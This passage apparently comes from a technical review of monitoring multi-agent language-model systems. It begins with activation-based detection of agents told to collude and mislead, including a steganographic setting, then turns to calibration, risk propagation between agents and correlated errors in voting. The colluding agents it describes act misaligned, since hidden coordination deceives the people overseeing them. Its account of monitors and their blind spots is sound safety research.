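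These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on new cases, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' own activations. Mohsin and Rahman's objection also applies, because the colluders were told to mislead and the study includes no agents that refused those instructions, so the words may reflect the instructions. The colluding pair had also talked in private, which alone could give them concepts in common. A pair of honest agents that had also talked in private would be a useful comparison.

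Molinari and Bettineschi's detection method, J-PACT, needs no labelled examples and no list of suspicious words. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. If $z_{i,c}$ is the share of concept $c$ in agent $i$'s mixture, the amount that agents $i$ and $j$ have in common is $g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$. In a group of $N$ agents, the pair's score for that concept is

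$$r_{ij,c} = \max\left(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)} \sum_{k \ne i,j} \left(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\right)\right)$$

If a concept has a share of 4% in all four agents, every pair has 4% in common and scores zero. If it has a share of 4% in two agents and is absent from the others, that pair scores 4%. Concepts that the task evokes in every agent therefore cancel out. J-PACT averages the scores over concepts, layers and rounds, and reports the pair with the highest average.

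Averaged over four models, J-PACT had an AUROC of 0.921 on Core, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. On Stego, the two methods were almost equal. J-PACT's AUROC on Core rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. When it detected collusion on Core or Stego, it almost always divided the four agents correctly into two pairs. It cannot identify which pair is colluding, because the same amount is subtracted from both.

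On Transfer, J-PACT scored at chance (0.519), while the probes reached 0.729. J-PACT had only one set of activations from each agent in a Transfer run, but three on Core. The agents also had different jobs, so honest agents could share concepts related to their roles. The medicines chain would have the same problem because its four agents all do different work.

Molinari and Bettineschi also tested whether the words they read in an agent's activations affect its behaviour. In the card game, one agent must infer from its partner's remarks whether a count is low, medium or high. When they swapped the directions for "negative" and "hot" in that agent's activations, it mistook 57% of low counts for high ones, compared with 2% normally. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the agent's answer depended on the directions.

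### What probing requires

The monitor needs every agent's activations, recorded while the agents work. A team can record them if it runs open-weight models on its own computers, but the provider of a hosted model normally returns only text and keeps the weights and activations. Rose and colleagues point out that providers can run probes on their own models. However, if a system's agents use models from several providers, no single provider has the activations for the whole group.

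Most probes also need labelled examples, which researchers have obtained mainly by telling agents to collude. Real cases are rarer, and what the agents were doing in them is harder to establish. J-PACT needs no labels, but all the agents must run on the same model and have similar roles.

A team with a trained probe and access to activations still needs to set the alarm threshold for its own system. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from committee decisions to code review without changing the threshold, the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. Moving a probe in the other direction raised it to 4.0%. To reset the threshold, the team needs only honest runs of the new task, with their activations recorded.

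## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the result

An engineer who runs the medicines chain on a hosted model cannot read its activations, but she can still ask how likely each output is to be right. Suppose the searcher finds the relevant leaflets 80% of the time, the analyst writes a sound note 80% of the time, and both agents state that confidence. Multiplying the two figures gives a 64% chance that both agents succeed. The true chance can be far from 64% even though both figures are correct, because the multiplication assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent.

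### How to obtain a confidence figure

The simplest method is to instruct the analyst to end its note with the probability that the note is right. This adds one line and works with any model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review research on such figures and add their own experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They report that models tend to state high, round numbers and may adapt them to what the listener seems to want. Like the reasons that agents state, the figure may not reflect the model's internal state.

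Engineers can also use token probabilities to estimate a model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of that exact text. Longer texts score lower simply because they have more tokens, so researchers usually adjust for length. A model that is certain of its answer may divide its probability among several wordings, such as "do not combine" and "avoid taking together", which lowers the probability of each. Engineers can instead show the model its own answer and measure the probability it gives to the word "True". Some providers do not expose token probabilities, and training on human preferences can make them less reliable.

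Sampling needs only the model's text. The engineer has the analyst write, say, ten notes from the same extracts, and another model groups the notes that mean the same thing. Two notes belong together if each implies the other. If $p(C)$ is the share of notes in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_C p(C)\,\ln p(C)$$

If seven notes describe the combination as safe below a certain dose, two as safe at any dose and one as dangerous, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The entropy is also 0 when all ten agree on the same wrong answer. The method takes a lot of computation, with ten generations and up to 90 comparisons to test each of the 45 pairs in both directions.

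Sampling is harder to apply to actions than to text. Two different database queries may return the same result, so comparing their wording would exaggerate the disagreement. Resampling, like rerunning, would also repeat real effects such as sending an e-mail.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) divides existing methods into the same three families and argues that they cannot capture uncertainty over a long run. According to *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), existing methods typically judge a whole run by its final action.

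### Calibrated but useless

To measure calibration, researchers compare the stated confidence with the share of answers that turn out right. Suppose the medicines system answers 100 questions and attaches one of two figures to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

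$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09. When a system states many different figures, researchers first sort them into ranges. The result depends on the ranges they choose, and small samples tend to inflate it.

Now suppose the system gives every answer a confidence of 69%. Since 69 of the 100 answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But a pharmacist with time to recheck 40 answers would have to choose them at random, and would find about 12 of the 31 wrong ones. With the original confidence figures, she could recheck the 40 answers marked 60% and find 16.

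AUROC here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, counting ties as half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the original figures score 0.58. Replacing 90% with 75% would calibrate the original figures but leave their AUROC at 0.58, because the answers would stay in the same order.

Lin and colleagues produced a useless forecaster of this kind in an experiment on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. At each step, Llama-3.1-8B stated the probability that it would complete the task. These probabilities had an ECE of 0.650. Their AUROC was 0.293, which means the model tended to be more confident in runs that failed. The researchers then applied a standard correction, which can change the probabilities but not reverse their order. Because the order was wrong, the correction could do no better than assign almost the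 same probability to every step, about 11%, which was the share of steps that belonged to successful runs. The ECE fell below 0.001 and the AUROC was 0.498. Judged by ECE alone, this method would have been the best of the four compared.

### Sources of uncertainty and what to do about them

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents fail when they do not act on their uncertainty: they proceed before resolving an ambiguity, pass errors along or commit to something that is hard to undo. The right response depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources:

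| Source | In the medicines example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the request | "My blood pressure tablets" could mean two products | Ask the patient |
| Missing knowledge | The analyst's model has learned nothing about a new medicine | Look it up or refer the question to a pharmacist |
| Unreliable tools | The search returns an outdated leaflet | Repeat the search or check another source |
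| Accumulated error | The searcher misreads a name and every later step builds on it | Return to the faulty step and plan again |
| Dependence between agents | The checker shares the analyst's blind spot because both use the same model | Give their agreement less weight, keep dissenting views or bring in an arbiter |

An orchestrator given only a confidence figure of 60% cannot tell whether to run a search or ask the patient. A search will not establish which tablets she has at home, and asking her how two drugs interact would probably waste her time.

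The five sources of uncertainty overlap. Doubt about a search tool comes partly from missing knowledge, which a second query may reduce. Accumulated error is the effect of an earlier problem on later steps. *UProp* (2025) separates the uncertainty in a decision itself from the uncertainty that comes from outside it, and finds that the latter matters for judging a sequence of decisions.

### A proof with one coin

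Lin and colleagues use a coin example to prove that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give a miscalibrated confidence for the whole run. An agent takes two steps, both of which must succeed. A single toss of a fair coin decides the outcome, with both steps succeeding on heads and failing on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated at both steps. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time.

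In a second case, the first step succeeds if the coin lands heads and the second succeeds if it lands tails. The agent still states 50% confidence in each step and is still perfectly calibrated. The product is again 25%, but the run never succeeds. Because the stated figures are the same in both cases, no formula that uses only those figures can give the right answer in both.

For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the missing information is the correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes:

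$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the searcher and the analyst each succeed 80% of the time and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 72% of the time. Multiplying the two success rates gives 64%, which would be correct only if their successes were uncorrelated.

The product is too pessimistic, even though early errors cause later ones, because the analyst's 80% already includes the runs that the searcher spoiled. In this example, the analyst succeeds 90% of the time after a good search and 40% of the time after a bad one, which averages to 80%. Multiplying by 80% therefore understates how often the analyst succeeds after a good search.

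Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product of the agents' stated confidences too high. If both agents state 95% when their true rate is 80%, the product is about 90%, compared with a true joint rate of 72%. When the product is much too high, an engineer should therefore suspect the stated figures before positive correlation.

With three or more steps, even knowing each step's success rate and the correlation between every pair is not enough to work out how often the whole run succeeds. Suppose two steps succeed or fail on separate fair coin tosses, and a third succeeds only when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, but all three succeed 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their individual success rates. If the third step instead succeeds only when the first two differ, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but the three steps never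 all succeed.

### The exact chain

Multiplication gives the right answer if each rate counts only the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. Write $Y_t = 1$ if step $t$ succeeds. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{run succeeds}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

If the searcher succeeds 80% of the time, and the analyst succeeds 90% of the time after a good search, both succeed 72% of the time (0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72). The engineer can estimate the 90% by measuring how often the analyst succeeds after good searches.

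She will have fewer and fewer runs to count. If each step succeeds 95% of the time after a clean start, only about 377 of 1,000 runs reach the twentieth step without a failure. Errors also matter more there. Lin and colleagues define a coupling coefficient $\rho_t$, which is the correlation between success at step $t$ and having made no earlier mistake. If $p_t$ is the step's overall success rate, $q_t$ its rate after a clean start and $R_{t-1}$ the share of runs still clean before it, then

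$$q_t - p_t = \rho_t\,\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

If $p_t$ is 80% and the coupling is 0.1, the clean-start rate is 82% when 80% of runs are still clean and 88% when 20% are. Small dependences can therefore add up to a large error over a long run.

### Retries and the meaning of a successful step

The exact chain assumes that a run succeeds only if every step does. Retries break this assumption because they let a later step repair a failed one. Suppose the searcher and the analyst succeed independently, each 80% of the time, so both succeed in 64% of runs. If the orchestrator notices half of the failed searches and repeats each of those once, again with an 80% chance of success, the search succeeds 88% of the time and the pair 70.4%. Some of those successful runs contain a failed first search. The engineer can still use the formula if she treats the search and its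 retry as one step and measures their combined success rate.

She also has to decide what counts as success. A local label records whether a step achieved its own aim, such as finding a leaflet, while a survival label records whether the run can still succeed after it. In the second coin case, the first step succeeds locally on heads, but the run is already certain to fail. The survival label is therefore 0 on every toss, and the agent's 50% is not calibrated against this label.

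Lin and colleagues conclude that survival labels remove the problem, but this seems too strong. In the first coin case, the run can still succeed on exactly half of the tosses after step one, and on the same half after step two. A constant 50% is therefore still calibrated at both steps, but the product is 25% for a run that succeeds 50% of the time. Survival labels guarantee that the run succeeds exactly when every step does, but the engineer still has to multiply the conditional rates. The labels are also hard to obtain, because nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed.

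In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent states at each step the probability that the whole task will succeed, and the researchers compare that figure with the final outcome. They chose this target instead of labels for individual steps because long tasks often have several valid next actions.

### Dependence in chained questions

The coin example shows that multiplication can fail. To measure how far it fails in practice, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions from school mathematics or trivia. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. The model answered each chain either in one shared context or in four separate ones, with 150 chains per condition.

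| Questions | Context | Single answers correct | All four correct | ECE of the multiplied confidences | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Shared | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| Mathematics | Separate | 79.2% | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| Trivia | Shared | 74.0% | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
| Trivia | Separate | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

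The multiplied confidences were far too high in every condition, mainly because of overconfidence. The model's stated confidence in single answers was between 90% and 98%, but those answers were right less than 80% of the time. In the shared mathematics chains, multiplying the stated confidences gave 84.0% on average, while multiplying the true success rates gave 37.2%. The actual success rate was 42.0%. Overconfidence raised the estimate by about 47 percentage points, and ignoring dependence lowered it by about 5. A simple statistical model fitted to the stated confidences reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.04 and 0.18 without accounting for dependence.

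The evidence for dependence is weak. Only one of the four correlations is distinguishable from zero, its interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers did not correct for testing four conditions. Low correlations are also expected with this design because no question used the answer to an earlier one, whereas in the medicines chain the analyst works directly from what the searcher found.

### Dependence in ALFWorld

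ALFWorld is closer to real agent work because each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B for 512 attempts at 134 household tasks, with at most 50 steps per attempt, and analysed 416 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal, so they could label each step without relying on a model's judgement. They compared repeated attempts at the same task because hard tasks alone would otherwise make errors look connected.

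| A step counts as correct if it | Coupling, Qwen3.5-9B | Coupling, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not move away from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| Is an action the environment allows | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| Moves closer to the goal | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

The two stricter labels show clear dependence in both models. The most lenient label shows little, and its interval for Llama includes zero, partly because about 96% of Llama's steps passed. Even so, the small coupling in Qwen's runs has a noticeable effect over many steps. Qwen had a 62.2% chance of taking 20 steps without moving away from the goal, while multiplying the separate step rates gave 49.0%. At 50 steps, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%. Both products were too low, as the formula predicts for positive coupling.

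A run can fail even if the agent never takes a wrong step, defined here as one that moves it away from the goal. Qwen took at least one wrong step in 201 of its 512 attempts, and about 10% of those attempts still succeeded. The reported rates also imply that roughly 70 of the other 311 attempts failed, which can happen when an agent uses up its 50 steps without making enough progress.

In about 60% of the attempts with a backward step, Qwen later got back to where it had been. Lin and colleagues attribute the eventual failures to the steps spent undoing the errors. This is plausible, but difficult tasks may cause both the wrong steps and the failures, and the success rate after an error is consistent with both explanations.

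Qwen's stated confidence in its individual steps was about 22 points too low over the first ten steps and 31 points too low over the last ten, whereas stated confidence on the chained questions was too high. A team therefore cannot apply a correction from one task to another.

All of these experiments used a single agent, and the long runs used fairly small models in one simulated environment, so they do not establish how strongly the searcher's and the analyst's errors would depend on each other. The product may be a reasonable approximation for a short chain whose agents check their inputs independently. A team with enough finished runs whose outcomes are known may do better to estimate the whole run's probability of success directly.

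## How one agent's error raises the risk for the next

To catch doubtful outputs during a run, a team needs a risk figure for each output as it appears. An agent's confidence in its own work is not enough, because a writer agent can be rightly confident that it summarised a note accurately even when the note is wrong. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that combines the risk an agent creates with the risk it inherits.

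### Deriving the rule

An output $v$ can be wrong because the agent made a mistake of its own, which has probability $u_v$, or because it accepted a wrong input. Suppose that input $p$ is wrong with probability $r_p$ and that the agent accepts it, if it is wrong, with probability $\alpha_{pv}$. The chance that this input spoils the output is $\alpha_{pv}r_p$, and the chance that it does no harm is $1-\alpha_{pv}r_p$. The output is right only if the agent makes no mistake and none of its inputs does harm. Multiplying those chances and subtracting the result from 1 gives the risk:

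$$r_v = 1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p\in \text{Pa}(v)}(1-\alpha_{pv}\,r_p)$$

$\text{Pa}(v)$ is the set of outputs with an arrow to $v$ in the execution graph. If this set is empty, the risk is $u_v$. An agent that produces two outputs has two nodes, so the rule also works for revisions and open discussions.

The multiplication requires two assumptions:

- Errors that arrive from different inputs are independent of each other.
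- The agent's own mistakes are independent of the errors it inherits.

Neither is safe. Suppose two searchers are each wrong 10% of the time, and an analyst that makes no mistakes of its own accepts everything they send. The rule gives the analyst a risk of 19%, but if both searchers rely on the same outdated leaflet and always fail together, the true risk is 10%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading or overlong context may also make an agent more likely both to accept an error and to add one. As with multiplied confidences, such dependence makes the estimate too pessimistic if its input rates are right.

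The formula is a form of the noisy-OR, which researchers used in expert systems long before language model agents existed. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) applied it to disorders of apple trees. An expert put the chance of harmful late growth at 10% with no known cause, 60% after a warm autumn, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. The formula predicts 91% for the last figure, given the first three. It suits causes that can each produce the effect alone, so it does not cover inputs that do harm only in combination, such as two correct notes that give doses in different units.

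### The risk along the medicines chain

Suppose the four agents have the following risks and acceptance rates:

| Agent | Own risk | Accepts a wrong input | Calculation | Risk of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 10% | – | – | 10.0% |
| Analyst | 10% | 90% | 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.100) | 18.1% |
| Checker | 5% | 30% | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.181) | 10.2% |
| Writer | 2% | 100% | 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 1.0 × 0.102) | 12.0% |

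The risk in the writer's answer is six times the writer's own 2%. The risk then falls because the checker rejects 70% of wrong notes and the rule counts a rejected error as harmless. That assumption is reasonable only if a rejection leads to a better answer. If the checker attaches a warning and the writer ignores it, the patient still reads the wrong advice.

Changing only the checker's acceptance rate gives:

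| Checker accepts | Risk of the verdict | Risk of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of wrong notes | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| 100% | 22.2% | 23.8% |

If the note went to the writer unchecked, the final risk would be 19.7%. A checker that accepts more than about 76% of wrong notes therefore makes the system worse, because it adds its own 5% risk of error and stops too few of the analyst's errors. The acceptance rate also depends on the kind of error. A checker without the extracts cannot see that a dose limit is missing, so it would accept close to 100% of notes with that kind of error.

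Henrion shows that a mistake in an estimated probability shrinks with every uncertain link it passes through. If the searcher's true risk were 30% instead of 10%, the final risk would rise only from 12.0% to 16.5%. The same 20-point mistake in the writer's own risk would raise the final risk to 29.9%. An engineer with limited time should therefore measure the last agents' risks most carefully.

### How well the rule ranks outputs

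Liu and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics, medical examination questions and short programming tasks. They used four open-weight models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters and three arrangements of four agents:

- a chain of a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver
- a hierarchy in which a summariser combined the answers of three specialists
- an open discussion among agents without fixed roles

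Each agent's own risk came from either its stated confidence or its token probabilities. The rule's figure had a higher AUROC than the last agent's own risk in 67 of 72 comparisons. The average gain, calculated from the reported results, was about 0.05. It was largest in the chain (0.065) and smaller in the hierarchy (0.048) and the discussion (0.042). For medical questions in the chain, the rule raised the AUROC from 0.600 to 0.791 when risk came from Qwen3-8B's stated confidence.

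The rule made the ranking worse in five cases:

| Arrangement | Task | Model | Source of own risk | AUROC without the rule | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | Token probabilities | 0.715 | 0.677 |
| Chain | Programming | Qwen3-14B | Token probabilities | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| Hierarchy | Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | Token probabilities | 0.564 | 0.541 |
| Hierarchy | Mathematics | Gemma-3-12B | Token probabilities | 0.535 | 0.498 |
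| Hierarchy | Medicine | Qwen3-14B | Stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.664 |

The paper's abstract reports larger-sounding gains of 6.10% in AUROC and 47.58% in the prediction rejection ratio. That ratio measures how much accuracy improves when a team discards the most uncertain outputs first, with 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding every wrong output before any right one. Both gains are for intermediate agents in the open discussion. For final answers, the median gains were 7.32% and 41.36%. Percentages exaggerate improvements in the rejection ratio because it often started near zero. In one case it rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

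Both measures depend only on the ranking of the outputs, so the tests support using the rule to decide which answers to recheck first, but they don't show that its figures are calibrated.

One run in the paper shows the rule working well. In the problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third swim away and another third enter a cave, which leaves 12. The planner got this right, but the critic suggested that the second third might refer to the penguins still there, which would leave 16. The refiner and the solver adopted the suggestion. The solver put its own risk at 10%, while the rule gave 73.8%. Much of the higher figure came from the critic's estimate of its own risk, which was 75%. If that estimate had also been 10%, the rule would have given about 37%.

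### Asking agents what they accepted

Liu and colleagues ask each agent, after it has written its output, to rate from 0 to 1 how much it relied on each incoming message, and they use the rating as $\alpha$. They ask because nobody knows during a run which inputs are wrong, so nobody can directly observe how often an agent accepts wrong ones.

This replaces the intended quantity with a different one. Suppose the checker compares a note with the extracts, finds it correct and approves it. The checker would truthfully report a high reliance on the note, perhaps 0.95, even though it would have rejected a wrong note. The rule would then pass on nearly all of the analyst's risk, as if no check had taken place, and give the final answer a risk of 22.9%.

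Some evidence supports agents' reports of how much they relied on a message. In the open discussions, Liu and colleagues recorded whether receivers repeated errors from messages known to be wrong. Receivers that reported the least reliance repeated the error 5.0% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97.3% of the time. However, agents running on the same model may make the same mistake independently and then report high reliance because their answers match. The test also covered only discussions in which every agent proposed a complete answer, whereas a checker in a chain doesn't propose one.

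In nine comparisons with Qwen3-8B, the rule raised AUROC by 0.099 on average over stated confidence alone. Setting every acceptance rate to 1 would still have given a gain of 0.088, so most of the improvement came from including upstream uncertainty rather than from agents' self-reports of which messages they had accepted.

An engineer could instead measure acceptance by planting errors. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer questions and then showed them the answers of six simulated colleagues. When all six gave the same wrong answer, models that had started with the right one abandoned it 62.9% of the time. The rate was 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the checker in the medicines chain accepted errors at these two rates, the final risk would be 10.0% and 23.0% respectively. The rates are only a rough guide,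 because the models saw six unanimous answers and the checker sees one analyst's note, but they vary enough between models that a team should measure its own.

### When a doubtful sender is good news

In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a summariser received three answers to an arithmetic problem, accepted the two wrong ones and rejected the right one. The rule gave the final answer a risk of 46.9%, which was a useful warning, but the risk was that high only because the agents that were wrong had expressed some doubt. Rejecting the right answer added almost nothing to the risk, because the rule counts a message only as a possible source of error.

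Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that a higher upstream risk can never lower the rule's estimate if the agent's own risk and its acceptance rates stay the same. The rule can give an agent a lower risk than its sender, as it does for the checker, but its estimate cannot reflect that a sender's unreliability is a reason to trust an agent that disagreed. When the checker overrules a note, its verdict is more likely to be right if the note was probably wrong than if the note was probably right.

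Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), learns two effects for each exchange, one for a right sender ($\delta^{(0)}$) and one for a wrong sender ($\delta^{(1)}$). A text encoder turns the question, both agents' roles and both messages into a list of numbers, and a small neural network calculates the two effects from it. The method then weights them by the sender's estimated risk:

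$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_{p\in \text{Pa}(v)}\bigl[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + \hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $b_v$ is the evidence from the receiver's own uncertainty, expressed as log-odds, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose the checker overrules a note, with $b_v=-2$, $\delta^{(0)}=2$ and $\delta^{(1)}=-1$. The verdict's estimated risk falls from 43% to 8% as the note's chance of being wrong rises from 10% to 80%. For the same rise, with the same $b_v$ and an acceptance rate of 10%, Liu and colleagues' rule would raise its estimate from 13% to 19%.

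Weighting the effects in log-odds is an approximation. The exact method calculates the risk separately for a right and a wrong note, then averages the two probabilities, which would give 45% and 14%. Ganguly and colleagues chose the approximation because it needs only one calculation per agent, while the exact average over $k$ uncertain inputs has $2^k$ cases.

The tests of IE-Prop covered chains, fully connected systems and hierarchies of four agents, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On school mathematics and medical questions, its AUROC for final answers was about 0.05 higher on average than that of a trained model that read the last agent's output but not the incoming messages. The exchange between agents therefore contained information missing from the answer alone.

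IE-Prop also beat PropUQ-MAS in 42 of 54 comparisons on those tasks, by 0.06 on average. The gain averaged about 0.08 with the two smaller models but 0.02 with the largest. When the largest model's own risk came from its token probabilities or from how widely they were spread, IE-Prop was ahead in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

Part of the advantage probably comes from training. IE-Prop learned from finished runs in which every agent's output was labelled right or wrong, while PropUQ-MAS needs no training. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two sets of questions and tested it on a third, seven of nine comparisons with PropUQ-MAS showed no clear difference, and each method did better in one of the other two. A medicines service that trained IE-Prop on examination questions therefore could not count on it to outperform PropUQ-MAS on patients' questions. To train it on the service's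 own runs, somebody would have to judge every note and verdict.

Runs where the sender was right give the objection some support. In these runs, upstream error cannot explain the receiver's mistake, but the receiver may have wrongly overruled the sender. On medical questions in the chain, IE-Prop separated right receivers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88 for the three model sizes.

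The two learned effects may not mean what their names suggest. Ganguly and colleagues tested the method with each sender's true state and then with the opposite state. In the hierarchy, predictions were better with the opposite state, by 0.283 in AUROC. Extra training made the effects match the senders' true states but barely changed the accuracy of the normal predictions. An engineer can therefore use IE-Prop's risk estimate, but a negative $\delta^{(1)}$ does not prove that the checker corrects errors. Identifying what caused a failure requires the rerun experiments described earlier.

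### Scoring the system from repeated runs

*Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents MATU, a method that runs the whole system ten times on the same question and measures how much the runs differ, including in their intermediate steps. The paper does not model how errors pass between agents.

MATU uses an embedding model to turn each message or tool result into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists from one agent in one run form a table with a row for each step, and the tables differ in length because agents take different numbers of steps. Tensor decomposition then approximates all the tables using a few shared patterns. If the runs follow similar reasoning, the approximations are close to the originals. MATU repeats this with different numbers of patterns and adds up the differences between the approximate and original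 tables. A larger total means greater uncertainty.

In one example, all ten runs correctly found the distance between two points, but some were concise, some corrected a mistake along the way and some contained many extra steps. MATU gave an uncertainty of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that adds up uncertainty over the steps gave 0.88, apparently because the longer runs had more steps to add.

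Chen and colleagues tested MATU on three multi-agent frameworks, three models and three sets of questions. MATU had the highest AUROC in all 27 combinations, but its values ranged only from 0.55 to 0.75. Like semantic entropy, MATU cannot detect a mistake that every run repeats.

### What an operator can learn during a run

The methods differ most in when they give a result. *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, which uses the same noisy-OR formula as PropUQ-MAS but estimates every risk before the agents start. It learns from labelled examples how well each agent's role description fits the question and how easily errors spread between agents. Its average AUROC for identifying faulty agents was 0.846. Because it does not use the agents' messages, it can identify agents badly suited to a question but cannot detect that a particular note has lost its dose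 limit.

| Method | When the score is available | What it requires | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluProp | Before the run | Labelled examples for training | Each agent |
| PropUQ-MAS | After each output | A confidence figure and self-reported acceptance | Each output |
| IE-Prop | After the run | Labelled runs for training and a finished trace | Each output |
| MATU | After ten runs | Ten complete runs and an embedding model | The system on one question |

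IE-Prop may not strictly need a finished trace. Its estimate for each agent uses only that agent's message and earlier ones, so a team could probably compute it during the run. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this.

Liu and colleagues compared PropUQ-MAS and MATU on medical questions with a chain of Qwen3-8B agents. PropUQ-MAS took 1.3 seconds per question with token probabilities and 4.3 seconds with stated confidence, of which the rule itself accounted for about 0.2 seconds. MATU took 41.4 seconds. PropUQ-MAS also had a higher AUROC, at 0.842 and 0.791 compared with 0.718 for MATU. Liu and colleagues had to write their own version of MATU because no official code was available, so the difference in AUROC is less certain than the difference in time, which arises because MATU runs the system repeatedly.

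In the medicines chain, an operator using PropUQ-MAS could stop after an unusually risky note and order another search before the writer starts. The operator should set the threshold for stopping from finished runs with known outcomes. With MATU, the operator could only hold back the final answer, and would not know from the score which agent's work to repeat.

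## How much agreement among agents proves

An operator can also give the same question to several agents and see whether they agree. Suppose five analysts, instead of one, judge whether the patient may take the two medicines together, and all five say yes. The argument for believing them runs:

1. Each analyst is right more often than not.
2. Their mistakes are independent.
3. They agree.
4. Therefore the answer is very probably right.

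If the premises hold, the operator can calculate how probable. Write $Y=1$ if the medicines are safe together and $v_j$ for the vote of agent $j$. For $m$ agents,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid v_1,\dots,v_m)}{P(Y=0\mid v_1,\dots,v_m)} = \log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{P(v_j\mid Y=1)}{P(v_j\mid Y=0)}$$

The first term on the right is 0 if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An analyst who is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 by voting yes. Five such independent votes add 4.24, giving odds of 69 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. If the other four analysts copied the first, the operator still sees five yes votes, but the copied votes add nothing and the probability is 70%.

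Lin and colleagues point out that even independent votes should have equal weight only if they are equally informative. One analyst with 90% accuracy adds 2.20 to the log-odds that an answer is correct, more than two analysts with 70% accuracy add together (1.69).

When a question has many possible answers, agents that get it wrong may give different wrong answers, so an answer with 40% of the votes can be right far more than 40% of the time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* that vote share understated accuracy in this way when each agent answered school mathematics questions on its own.

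### Why agents make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model share its misconceptions, and different models have many misconceptions in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. The rate was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using more accurate agents may not make a panel more independent.

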